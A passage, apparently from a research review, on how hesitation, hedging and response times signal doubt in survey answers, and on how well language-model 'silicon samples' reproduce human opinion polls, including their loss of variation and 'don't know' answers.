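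The researcher can conclude that the first person accepts the price and has shown no reservations. This doesn't prove they would pay, since agreeing is easy. The second person is prepared to say yes but probably has a reservation, so the researcher should ask what it is. If it's the price, the company could try £3. If the person needs to consult a partner, a family plan might help. If they dislike the app but don't want to tell the person showing it to them, the researcher should stop counting them as a customer.

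In the telephone calls, 36 of the 123 acceptances (29%) were qualified. At the same rate, an app with 60% approval would have about 42% plain yeses and 18% qualified ones. The app's true rate could be quite different, because a friend asking for a favour is harder to refuse than a stranger with a questionnaire. Kendrick and Torreira also didn't study whether people later did what they had agreed to, so a company can't use their figures to decide how heavily to discount a hedged yes.

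### Differences in hedging habits

Some people hedge more than others even when they are equally sure. The meaning of a hedge can also vary by dialect. "Quite good" usually means fairly good in Britain and very good in the United States, so a program that counts "quite" as a hedge will misread many Americans.

In 1975, the linguist Robin Lakoff argued, mainly from personal observation, that women hedge more than men. William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins then studied recordings of court testimony and concluded that hedging and similar habits had more to do with low social status and inexperience in court than with being a woman. Occupation may also affect how people hedge. Mhlanga, Gotosa and colleagues studied three male nurses in Zimbabwe and treated their hedges in Shona as a way of managing conversations at work. Three men are too few to establish a difference between the sexes, but a nurse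 may hedge to put a patient at ease without being unsure of what he is saying.

*Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence across speakers of American English* (Roberts, Margutti and Takano, 2011) repeated the silence experiment with American, Italian and Japanese listeners in their own languages. Longer silences lowered the ratings in all three groups, but the average ratings differed between groups, which the researchers attribute to different expectations of agreement. *How Long is Too Long* (Kohtz and Niebuhr, 2017) found a similar decline among 28 German listeners, particularly beyond 600 milliseconds. The direction of the effect seems fairly general, but a cut-off that works in one language may not work in another.

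A raw count of hedges is therefore a poor measure of doubt. If one respondent hedges eight answers out of ten and another hedges two, the first looks four times as doubtful but may just have a more tentative manner. As with fillers, it helps to compare each answer with the person's own habits. The first respondent's two plain answers then stand out, as do the second's two hedged ones.

Even this comparison can fail if some questions call for more tact than others. A patient interviewed by a nurse might hedge only her complaints about the hospital, even though she is surest of those answers. It would help to ask her directly how sure she is, and to have someone from outside the hospital repeat the questions.

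## Hesitation in survey interviews

Conrad and Schober (2005), in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, give an example of a telephone interviewer doing exactly what she was trained to do. She asked a respondent whether they had done any work for pay the week before. The respondent began, "Eh, well," and explained that they were still getting paid but school was out. The interviewer said it was up to them and took the reply as a yes, but by the survey designers' definition, the answer should have been no.

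She trained in standardised interviewing, which requires interviewers to read each question as written and forbids them to explain its terms. The reasoning is that if some respondents get an explanation and others don't, they have answered different questions. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer also reads the question as written but can then explain it to anyone who asks or seems confused. Supporters of this approach think it matters more that everyone understands the question the same way than that everyone hears the same words.

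To compare the two methods, researchers gave people fictional documents to answer from, so that each question had a right answer. One document was a receipt for a floor lamp, and the question was whether the person had bought any household furniture. On ambiguous cases like this, people were right 28% of the time in standardised interviews and 87% of the time when interviewers could volunteer explanations in their own words. Even when explanations were available, people asked for one in only 47% of the ambiguous cases, so in the rest interviewers had to decide who needed one.

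Explaining survey questions also changes people's answers outside the laboratory. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, had interviewers question 227 people from a national American sample twice, a week apart. When interviewers could explain the questions in the second interview, 22% of answers changed, compared with 11% when they couldn't. The purchases people listed after an explanation were also more likely to fit the official definitions. But interviews that allowed explanations took 80% longer. Interviewers could save much of that time if they knew which respondents were confused.

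### Signs of confusion

In 2004, Schober and Bloom looked for such signs in 42 laboratory telephone interviews that used fictional documents. Half were standardised and half conversational. They examined the first thing each respondent said after a question, leaving out cases where the respondent asked for an explanation.

When the case was ambiguous, respondents paused longer and were more likely to say "um" or "uh" or to correct themselves. They were also more likely to describe their situation ("I bought a floor lamp") instead of answering yes or no. Combinations of these cues also indicated that respondents needed an explanation, although often only in the standardised interviews.

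Someone answering from a receipt doesn't have to search their memory or form an opinion. The results therefore show that confusion about a question can make people hesitate, but not how often confusion is the reason they hesitate when talking about their own lives.

### Answers that people changed

In *Disfluencies and Gaze Aversion in Unreliable Responses to Survey Questions*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2012) studied people answering for themselves. Eight professional interviewers questioned 42 Dutch university students by telephone or face to face, in either a standardised or a conversational style. Seven of the 18 questions were about facts, such as how many paid side jobs the student had held. The other 11 were about opinions on asylum seekers and illegal immigrants.

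The researchers couldn't check whether the answers were true, so they measured reliability in two ways. They noted whether a student changed an answer before the next question. After the interview, they gave the student a paper questionnaire that repeated 13 of the questions with official definitions added.

The count of disfluencies included fillers, noticeable pauses, self-repairs and restarts, and 79% were fillers. The table shows how often students changed their first answer during the interview.

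| Interviews | Fluent answers changed | Disfluent answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| Telephone | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Face to face | 1.6% | 14.5% |
| Standardised | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Conversational | 3.6% | 15.4% |

Schober and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only "um"s and "uh"s as disfluencies. This check matters because a reply such as "three, no, two" could count as both a disfluency and a changed answer, which would make the link between the two partly circular.

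Disfluencies were more common on the telephone, where students used 12.2 fillers per 100 words compared with 6.4 face to face. They were also less informative there. Perhaps students on the telephone used "uh" where a frown or a glance would have been enough in person.

The figures from the conversational interviews are harder to interpret because an interviewer who heard "uh" might have offered a definition, which might have led the respondent to change the answer. This couldn't happen in the standardised interviews, so their comparison of 4.1% with 0.6% is easier to interpret, but it is probably based on only about seven changed answers.

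### How much an "uh" reveals

Students were disfluent at some point on about half of the questions. At that rate, 500 of every 1,000 first answers in a survey would be disfluent. At the overall rates in the table, people would change 49 of the disfluent answers and about 10 of the fluent ones, so about 82% of the changed answers would be disfluent. But people would keep 451 of the 500 disfluent answers, or about 90%.

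An interviewer who has time to check only half the answers should therefore check the disfluent ones. Deleting the disfluent answers would be a mistake, because it would remove nine that people stood by for every one they changed.

If a silicon sample returns only answer codes, the researcher can't use hesitation to find the difficult questions. Models also rarely leave a question unanswered, so the researcher can't use missing answers either.

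The best shortlist also depends on the question. Students used 19.1 fillers per 100 words on a question that made them recall and count things, compared with 5.7 on the opening questions, such as whether they studied full-time. An "uh" before "full-time" is more surprising than one before a total, and probably deserves more attention.

### What definitions corrected

The later questionnaire mainly tested whether students had understood the questions. Under its definition of a side job, for example, several duties under one contract count as one job. A student who waits tables and cleans for the same café might say "two" in the interview and write "one" after reading the definition.

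When the interviewer had not explained the question, students changed 32.1% of their disfluent answers and 21.9% of their fluent ones. Hesitation predicted these changes much less well than it predicted changes during the interview. If half of the answers were disfluent, only 59% of the changed answers would be disfluent.

The likely reason is that people often misunderstand a question without noticing. In another of the group's studies, 125 people answered official American survey questions about smoking, including whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Some counted cigars or marijuana, while others left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or hadn't bought themselves. Because of these differences, 10% of respondents got the wrong follow-up questions. Someone who is sure that cigars count has no reason to hesitate, so the interviewer wouldn't hear any sign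 of the misunderstanding.

When conversational interviewers had explained the question, the difference between disfluent and fluent answers reversed. Students changed none of their disfluent answers and 18.7% of their fluent ones. Schober and colleagues argue that the interviewer had already cleared up whatever made the student hesitate, so the printed definition had nothing left to correct. This makes sense, but the data come from only eight students, and all the changes to fluent answers came from telephone interviews.

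If the explanation is right, anyone who uses old recordings to find doubtful answers should check what the interviewer said next. When a definition follows an "uh", the answer may be one of the more dependable ones in the file. Across all the conversational interviews, 89.3% of answers stayed the same on the questionnaire when the interviewer had explained the question, compared with 67.2% when she hadn't.

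### Looking away

The researchers filmed the face-to-face interviews, so they could also see when students looked away from the interviewer. Seventeen students looked away during at least one of the answers analysed. They changed 24.7% of the answers they gave while looking away and 4.3% of their other answers.

Schober and colleagues also give counts for each combination of cues:

| Cue | Answers | Changed | Share changed |
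|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluent and looked away | 36 | 9 | 25% |
| Disfluent only | 75 | 7 | 9% |
| Looked away only | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Neither | 191 | 2 | 1% |

These seem to be changes made during the interview, although the paper describes them as changes between the interview and the questionnaire. The 15 questions used to measure changes during the interview, asked in 21 interviews, would give the 315 answers reported, and the rates match those results too. If so, 16 of the 19 changed answers (84%) were disfluent, but students kept 95 of the 111 disfluent answers (86%). Both percentages are close to those in the 1,000-answer example.

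Both cues together look like the strongest warning, although this rests on nine changed answers. Looking away did not predict changes on the later questionnaire. Without an explanation, students changed 27.3% of their answers whether or not they had looked away. People may look away while making up their minds, which has little to do with whether they have understood the question, but the sample is too small to be sure.

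Interviewers made little use of this cue. In an earlier analysis of the Dutch interviews, Conrad, Schober and Dijkstra found that conversational interviewers glanced at the student during 80% of the turns in which the student looked away, but were no more likely to offer an explanation. Nobody had told them to treat looking away as a sign of confusion, and they may have been busy with their laptops.

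### Answers that come too fast or too slow

Response time is the easiest of these cues to collect, since software can record it even when nobody speaks. Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Fast Times and Easy Questions*, review several studies that link slow answers to weak opinions or missing knowledge:

- In 1991, Bassili and Fletcher found that people who changed their minds when they heard a counterargument had taken longer to give their original answer. Heerwegh found a similar link between slow answers and unstable attitudes in a web survey.
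- Bassili found that response time predicted whether people would vote as they said they would better than their own reports of how certain they were.
- Draisma and Dijkstra found that correct answers came fastest, followed by incorrect answers. Replies that gave no real answer were slowest.

The second result is especially interesting because it suggests that asking people how sure they are doesn't fully replace timing them.

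But a very fast answer can also mean that the respondent needs an explanation. Ehlen, Schober and Conrad tested this in 2005 with respondents who believed they were speaking to a computer, when in fact a researcher was playing recorded speech over the telephone. Conrad and Schober report in their 2005 review that the delay before speaking was the best predictor of who needed an explanation. People who answered very quickly or very slowly benefited more from one than people in between. The researchers interpreted quick answers as a sign of overconfidence and slow ones as a sign of confusion.

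The researchers then offered explanations only when an answer came too fast or too slow. One version set different limits for different age groups. Respondents were as accurate as those who received an explanation every time. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers acted on the cue and the answers improved. The limit on fast answers also partly solves the problem of respondents who are sure that cigars count, since they might answer fast enough to trigger an explanation.

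Researchers still have to decide what counts as too fast. Yan and Tourangeau found that response times in four web surveys depended on the number of clauses in the question, the number of answer options, and the respondent's age, education and internet experience. A seven-second delay could mean that the respondent is unsure or that the question is long. *The time it takes to reveal embarrassing information*, which analysed 319 telephone interviews, found that people answered sensitive questions faster than other questions. A rule that treats every fast answer as overconfident would therefore misread some of these answers.

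Deciding when to start the clock is also difficult. Some interviewers press a key when they finish reading the question and again when the respondent begins to speak. This assumes that people don't start thinking until the question ends, but some answer before the interviewer has finished reading.

### The same choice on different days

The Dutch students filled in the questionnaire straight after the interview. Researchers have to question the same person again on other days to see how a slow answer relates to reliability over a longer period. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* because developers often train AI systems on moral judgements collected only once from each person.

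In the larger of the two studies, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They attended up to ten online sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Participants made their own more common choice about 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones.

Participants took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice on a controversial pair, compared with 6 seconds when they made their usual choice. The analysis pooled everyone's responses, so the difference may arise partly because some people are both slower and less consistent.

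Slow responses, like disfluent ones, were usually stable. Across all six repeated pairs, responses that took at least nine seconds matched the participant's usual choice 92% of the time, compared with 93% for responses overall. But this comparison mixes easy and controversial pairs, which could hide some of the effect.

Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as the years of life a patient would gain or the patient's time on the waiting list. On the controversial pairs, participants were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which a person with almost equal reasons on both sides can easily answer differently next time.

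After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs, where 12% to 14% of their choices differed from the one they usually made. Changes made on the spot therefore reveal only a small part of the instability. To learn how firmly people hold a view, a researcher has to ask them again later, and can use response times to help decide which questions to repeat.

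### Interviews by video and by machine

Sun and Conrad (2025) come closest to a recent replication in *How Does Video Interviewing Affect the Interviewers' and Respondents' Paralinguistic Behaviors?* They analysed 710 questions and answers from 27 standardised interviews, 15 in person and 12 by video, recorded in 2014 with staff at the University of Michigan. The respondents were 46 years old on average, an improvement on student samples, although nearly all had a degree.

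Sun and Conrad measured whether respondents gave an "adequate" answer, one that matched an option in the question. Respondents who used fillers were less likely to give one. In the statistical model, a typical in-person respondent had about a 97% chance of giving an adequate answer without a filler and 88% with one. Pauses and self-repairs had no statistically significant effect. The results were similar in person and by video.

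This only partly supports the earlier findings. "Yes" is an adequate answer even if the respondent misunderstood the question. Sun and Conrad also counted fillers anywhere in the exchange, so some may have come after the inadequate answer, while the interviewer was trying to get a better one.

People may also hesitate differently with an AI interviewer. The Dutch students were disfluent on 55% of questions in conversational interviews, where the interviewer could help, and 44% in standardised ones, and they looked away about twice as often in the conversational interviews. They may have sensed that showing confusion was worthwhile. Schober and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Sharon Oviatt in which people were less disfluent with a computer than with another person. People who expect no help from a machine may show fewer signs of needing it.

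Some AI interviewers have had more basic problems with unclear answers and silences. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes a system that asked people to choose between options such as "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal". In the first round of interviews, if someone just said "liberal", the system recorded "somewhat liberal" without checking. Sometimes the respondent and the system each waited for the other to speak. The developers improved the system before the second round.

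Written interviews avoid this problem but contain no spoken hesitation. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), chatbots asked follow-up questions in a web survey of 1,800 people. The chatbots got more detailed answers, but respondents found the experience slightly less pleasant. A follow-up question can bring out a doubt missing from the first answer if the respondent is aware of it and willing to type it.

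In 2005, Conrad and Schober suggested that spoken interview systems begin with a few test questions to learn how quickly each person normally answers, then judge later delays against that pace.

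## Opinion polls answered by models

Most polls save only the option a person chose, so replacing people with a silicon sample doesn't remove hesitations like "uh" from the data. But the data still show some doubt when people choose "don't know" or a lukewarm option, and when people with similar backgrounds disagree with each other. Researchers can check whether silicon samples preserve these patterns by putting the same questions to models and to people.

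### Early results

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues wrote descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and asked a language model how each person would vote. The model matched people's votes 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in how simulated respondents perform.

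Votes are fairly easy to predict if you know which party someone supports. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of the 2024 election in which adding attitudes such as party identification and ideology to the persona affected accuracy the most. We therefore can't use a high match rate on votes to judge how well a model will do on questions where party matters less.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) asked ChatGPT to adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to those in the human survey, but the simulated ratings varied less, which makes the data unreliable for statistical inference. If simulated answers have half the spread of human ones, a researcher will calculate a margin of error half as wide as it should be.

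### Where the variation goes

The law of total variance helps explain how a silicon sample can get the average right and still lose most of the disagreement. Let Y be a person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), μ the share of everyone who says yes, and m the share in that person's group. Then:

Y − μ = (Y − m) + (m − μ)

The first bracket is how far the person is from their group, and the second is how far the group is from everyone. To get the variance, square both sides and take the average. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because deviations from a group's own average cancel out within the group. This leaves:

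Var(Y) = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

Suppose two groups are the same size. In group A, 70% of people say yes, and in group B, 40% do. A model gives every member the most common answer in their group.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in group A | 70% | 100% |
| Yes in group B | 40% | 0% |
| Yes in total | 55% | 50% |
| Gap between groups | 30 points | 100 points |
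| Variance within groups | 0.225 | 0 |
| Variance between groups | 0.0225 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.2475 | 0.25 |

The model's total is only five points off, and its total variance is almost exactly right. But group membership accounts for all of the variance in the model's answers, compared with 9% among people. Simulated members of the same group all give the same answer, so the results leave out the 35% of people who disagreed with most of their group.

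The same rule can also erase a real difference. If 70% of group A and 60% of group B say yes, the model answers yes every time for both, so the ten-point gap disappears and a majority opinion looks unanimous. The model removes the difference when both groups fall on the same side of 50% and exaggerates it when they fall on opposite sides.

Models don't follow this rule strictly. On a numerical scale, a model might instead give every respondent their group's average. The differences between groups would then be right, but the total variance would shrink, which is closer to what Bisbee found.

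### Personas that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès measured both parts of the variance for their 14,000 Europeans. They used the 31 details in each persona to predict answers to 15 questions, separately for the people and for each model. The table gives the average results as fractions of the variance in human answers.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
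| Not predictable from the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

As far as this method can detect, about four-fifths of the variation among people is unrelated to anything in the persona. Both models kept less than a third of that variation. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer much more strongly than the real person's answer. Some of the missing variation is measurement error, which nobody would want to reproduce, but the rest includes people's personal histories and whatever was on their minds that day.

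The models' answers also depended on different details than people's did. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, the persona's line about caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. Relying on the detail most similar to the question is a reasonable way to guess, but the models seem to give that detail too much weight.

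Simulated answers were closer than real ones to the typical answer for a given profile. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average for people with the same profile, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers. Individuals differ from their group's average, so a good guess at that average will be closer to it than their own answers tend to be.

Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the person each persona described. If its answers reflected nothing about that person beyond what the profile predicts, the correlation would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26. For GPT-5-mini, the expected correlation was 0.24 and the actual one was 0.26. The simulated answers therefore contained very little information about individuals beyond what their profiles predict.

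Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are not the strongest models available. The prompt also told them to play a "consumer", an odd role for questions about religion and immigration. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* found over-determination in four other models. It used ten questions from an American survey of social attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. For example, Americans' politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their actual confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated the influence of demographics at least as much as the smallest one did.

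### Pew's digital twins

In a trial published on 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center built digital twins from profile information and compared their results with high-quality opinion polls. Smith reports that the twins' estimates were poor, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

The twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and also made some answers look nearly universal. Giving each profile its most typical answer would produce both errors. It would widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans on questions where they lean in opposite directions, and make them look unanimous where they lean the same way. Pew's results are consistent with this explanation, though they don't rule out others, such as stereotypes in the training text.

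Many newer models can reason in steps before they answer, and users can set the amount of reasoning. Suchecki and Florès note that Pew found similar match rates at low, medium and high settings, both by person and by question. More reasoning can help a model use a person's profile better, but it can't recover facts that the profile leaves out.

Pew's report also has a chapter on how the twins express certainty and factual knowledge, which are both awkward to simulate. A person who says she is "not too sure" is describing her own state of mind, but the model has to infer from a profile how sure such a person would be. On a quiz question, the model can usually answer correctly, so it has to predict who wouldn't. Even a perfect simulation of reported certainty would omit response times, which Bassili found predicted voting better than people's own reports of certainty did.

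Pew has a stake in whether models can stand in for respondents. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, writes that real people answer all of Pew's surveys and that it doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew's findings are therefore worth checking against other research, and several academic groups have found the same kinds of error.

### Errors about particular groups

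One proposed use of silicon samples is to study groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Ratto (2026) tested this use in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer.

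This is a very easy standard to meet, since the average ignores group differences. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

Ratto also found that the models erased some differences in access to services and other aspects of lived experience. Suppose 95% of richer people and 80% of poorer people have a regular doctor. Most people in both groups would say "yes" when asked if they have one, so a model that gives the typical answer will answer "yes" for everyone. A health department using those answers to plan a new clinic would miss the people without a doctor, whom it wants to serve.

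*When Synthetic Users Fail* calculated how such errors would affect a team choosing which group to target with a product or message. The models inflated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. A team relying on them would have chosen the wrong group in half of the American cases and up to 72% of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, the models also produced a split between groups where real people showed none.

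### "Don't know" and other missing answers

Verasight began its tests by surveying 1,500 American adults and comparing their answers with those of several models. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises the results. The models' estimates of approval of Donald Trump and of voting intentions for Congress were wrong by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

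If a poll puts two candidates at 49% and 48%, the remaining 3% could decide the result, and a campaign would want to know who they are. A silicon sample that assigns them all to a candidate does not show the campaign which voters it could still try to persuade.

A model that gives typical answers will almost never answer "don't know", because that is hardly ever a group's most common answer. It can also omit much more popular answers for the same reason. Suchecki and Florès found that 20% of Europeans said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1% of simulated respondents. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, but only a third of people's.

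The models in *Plausible but Not Valid* lost the extremes of the scale, though models don't always lose the same part. Suchecki and Florès found fairly consistently that simulated answers were more concentrated than human ones. On average, the most popular option on each question attracted about 46% of simulated answers, compared with 30% of human answers.

Simulated respondents can miss options that people choose, and this shows clearly in questions that allow several answers. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* includes a chart highlighting options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) uses the term "support collapse" for cases where no simulated respondent chooses such an option.

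Doudkin built samples of up to 500 simulated respondents, each with only four characteristics, such as age band and region. The main analysis used three surveys and several models, and it paired each answer option with a model to give 128 combinations. In 66 of these, no simulated respondent chose the option.

Some of the missing answers were rare among people too. No model produced anyone who had recently married (3.7% of people) or been the victim of a crime (3.9%). Others were common:

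- In two of five models, nobody had visited an emergency room, compared with 22% of Americans.
- In two of three models, no German named immigration as an important issue, compared with 23% of real Germans.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 500 respondents shared only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions, but if 22% of people have visited an emergency room, the probability that even 57 independently chosen people would all say no is less than one in a million.

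Doudkin's prompt told the model to answer with what was "typical and plausible" for the person, but removing this instruction did not change the number of empty options on the survey where Doudkin tried it.

### Asking for a probability

Doudkin also asked each simulated respondent for the probability of ticking each option. Every option then received some support, but this is nearly guaranteed because any probability above zero counts. More usefully, the average error fell by between 4.5 and 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons where people could tick as many boxes as they liked.

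Two of the three models did worse on the German question, which allowed at most two choices. One model's probabilities implied that the average person would tick 6.2 boxes, and the other's implied 7.6, while real respondents ticked about 1.9 on average. Scaling the probabilities down to fit the limit fixed the problem.

In the two-group example, a model that gives accurate probabilities would report 70% and 40%, so it would get both the total and the gap right. But 70% can describe a group in which seven people in ten firmly support the policy and three firmly oppose it, or one in which each person is undecided and says yes seven times out of ten.

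A probability from a model doesn't distinguish between people who disagree with each other and people who can't make up their minds. A 70% probability of "yes" could describe a firm group, in which 70% always say yes and 30% always say no, or an undecided group, in which each person has a 70% chance of saying yes each time they are asked. The variance within the group is 0.21 in both cases. A pollster could tell the groups apart by interviewing the same people a month later, when the firm group would repeat its answers and 42% of the undecided group would change theirs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

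### Comparisons with simpler methods

A close match between a silicon sample and a published result may not mean that the model has simulated the people. To test this, Doudkin asked the same models, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The table gives the average error across nine comparisons.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Simulated respondents tick boxes | 12.39 points |
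| One question about the whole population | 6.27 points |
| Simulated respondents give probabilities, adjusted for any limit on choices | 5.34 points |

In all nine comparisons, asking the model directly for the totals was more accurate than having simulated respondents each choose an answer. Using the model's probabilities for each answer gave the lowest average error, but was more accurate than asking directly in only four comparisons. Since a model can come this close to published totals without simulating anyone, a good match is weak evidence that it has simulated individuals.

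The models may also have seen the published totals in training, so Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Using the national figures for each group produced an average error of 7.00 points, compared with 7.47 for the direct question and 7.65 for the better of the two methods with simulated respondents. These differences are small, but the silicon sample was the most expensive method and did not improve accuracy.

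In a later analysis of thirty groups, the models were better at predicting which groups would choose an option more or less often than average than at estimating the percentages. Researchers can use some human answers to correct part of this error, so statistical correction is more promising than the raw results suggest. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, opposite to Verasight's, but still concludes that the usual way of validating them is inadequate.

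*When Synthetic Users Fail* used a lookup table as its baseline. For any combination of characteristics, the table gives the most common answer among real people with those characteristics. The best models only tied with the table at predicting individual Americans' answers. The models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table across the 63 countries. The table needs human data, so a company entering a completely new market couldn't use one, but that company would also have no way to check the silicon sample.

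Models may do better when they have some of a person's real answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave three models part of each person's answers to a survey about vehicles and asked the models to fill in the rest. They compared the models with a much simpler program that chose the answer closest in meaning to one the person had already given.

On a survey about automated cars, the models beat the simple program whether they had 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers. On a survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than the program with 20% of the answers, and only some of them did better with more. The first survey is publicly available and the second isn't, so the models may have benefited from seeing the data, or similar data, in training. The surveys also cover different topics, so it's hard to be sure that this explains the difference.

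Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl had to remove 220 of the 646 people in the second survey because they had skipped questions or answered "don't know". Removing them is a sensible way to get a complete dataset, but it leaves even the human benchmark with no record of people who were unable or unwilling to answer.

### The best results, and the 2026 Senate races

Silicon samples do best on familiar, highly partisan questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* says that the company's first study had an error of about 4 percentage points on Trump's approval rating and did much worse on less familiar questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* covered a wider range of topics, including who uses meal-delivery apps and whether people thought they could beat a velociraptor in hand-to-hand combat. It concluded that simulated data suit political research best.

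After three largely discouraging studies, Verasight tried to build the strongest system it could. Its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that simulated respondents can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but still fail on almost everything else and in results for subgroups. The company regards simulated answers as predictions of public opinion, not measurements, so they are only as accurate as the model that produces them.

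Tests on past surveys can't show whether a model is predicting answers or recalling them from its training data, so Verasight also forecast 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026. It created 1,000 personas for each state from population data calibrated to the 2024 election, then used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how each persona would vote. The company froze its forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

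| | Silicon samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did somewhat better, but 14 races is a small sample. About half of the difference came from the silicon samples' larger lean towards Republicans. The mean squared error is the square of the lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so subtracting the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the silicon samples and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls. The silicon samples may have leaned Republican because the personas came from data calibrated to 2024. But the polls leaned the same way, so some voters may have moved late in the campaign.

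An 8.3-point error is quite good for a method that involves no interviews, and it might be useful in a state with no polls, but it would not help much in a close race. The forecasts also depended on human surveys, since Verasight used Pew's figures on party identification to build the personas.

Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a similar conclusion from Prolific, a survey platform that recruits human participants. Prolific's researchers tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans with increasingly detailed personas, the most detailed of which included interview transcripts. They recommended using simulation to explore ideas but not to measure opinion.

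In the Senate races, the simulated voters generally got the direction of differences between demographic groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 against a large voter poll. But they understated these differences, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated them. Verasight's system estimated a probability for each persona instead of choosing a single answer, which may explain some of the contrast.

The largest errors were for young voters, independents who didn't lean towards either party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These people's votes are relatively hard to predict from a persona, and many of them may not have decided five weeks before an election. An interviewer could ask undecided voters why they hadn't decided.

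## Preference tests, digital twins and simulated interviews

Before companies launch a product, they often show a description of it to a few hundred people and ask how likely they would be to buy it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Market researchers would like to run these tests on simulated respondents. But many people have no view of a new product until somebody asks them, so their answers, like the choices of undecided voters, are harder to predict than votes for a familiar party.

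### Turning a free reaction into a rating

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 surveys that 9,300 Americans had already answered about ideas for personal care products. The researchers work for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, which both stand to gain from cheaper product tests.

When they asked GPT-4o for a number, it usually chose 3, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. They then let the model answer in words and converted the words into a rating, a method they call semantic similarity rating. It works like this:

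1. The model receives a persona and a picture of the product description. It writes a short reaction, such as "I'd probably buy it."
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts the reaction into such a list (a vector). It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
3. A program calculates the cosine similarity between the reaction and each statement. This is 1 if the two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.
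4. Because all the sentences are about buying something, the five similarities are close together. The program therefore subtracts the lowest one from all five, then divides each result by their total.
5. The researchers repeat this with six differently worded sets of statements and average the results.

If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities, the share of the reaction that goes to rating r is:

pᵣ = (sᵣ − lowest s) / (sum of all five differences)

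Here is an example with invented similarities for "I'd probably buy it":

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Minus the lowest | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The average rating is 3.9. A forced choice of 4 would have hidden that "probably" could also mean 5, so the free text preserves some information that a single number would lose. The new method also made the overall results much more realistic. On a scale where 1 means that the simulated and human distributions are identical, GPT-4o scored 0.26 with direct ratings and 0.88 with the new method.

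But the shares only measure how close the wording is to each reference statement, not how undecided the shopper is. The middle statements express either indifference or uncertainty, so a shopper who doesn't care about body wash and one who can't make up her mind both score near 3.

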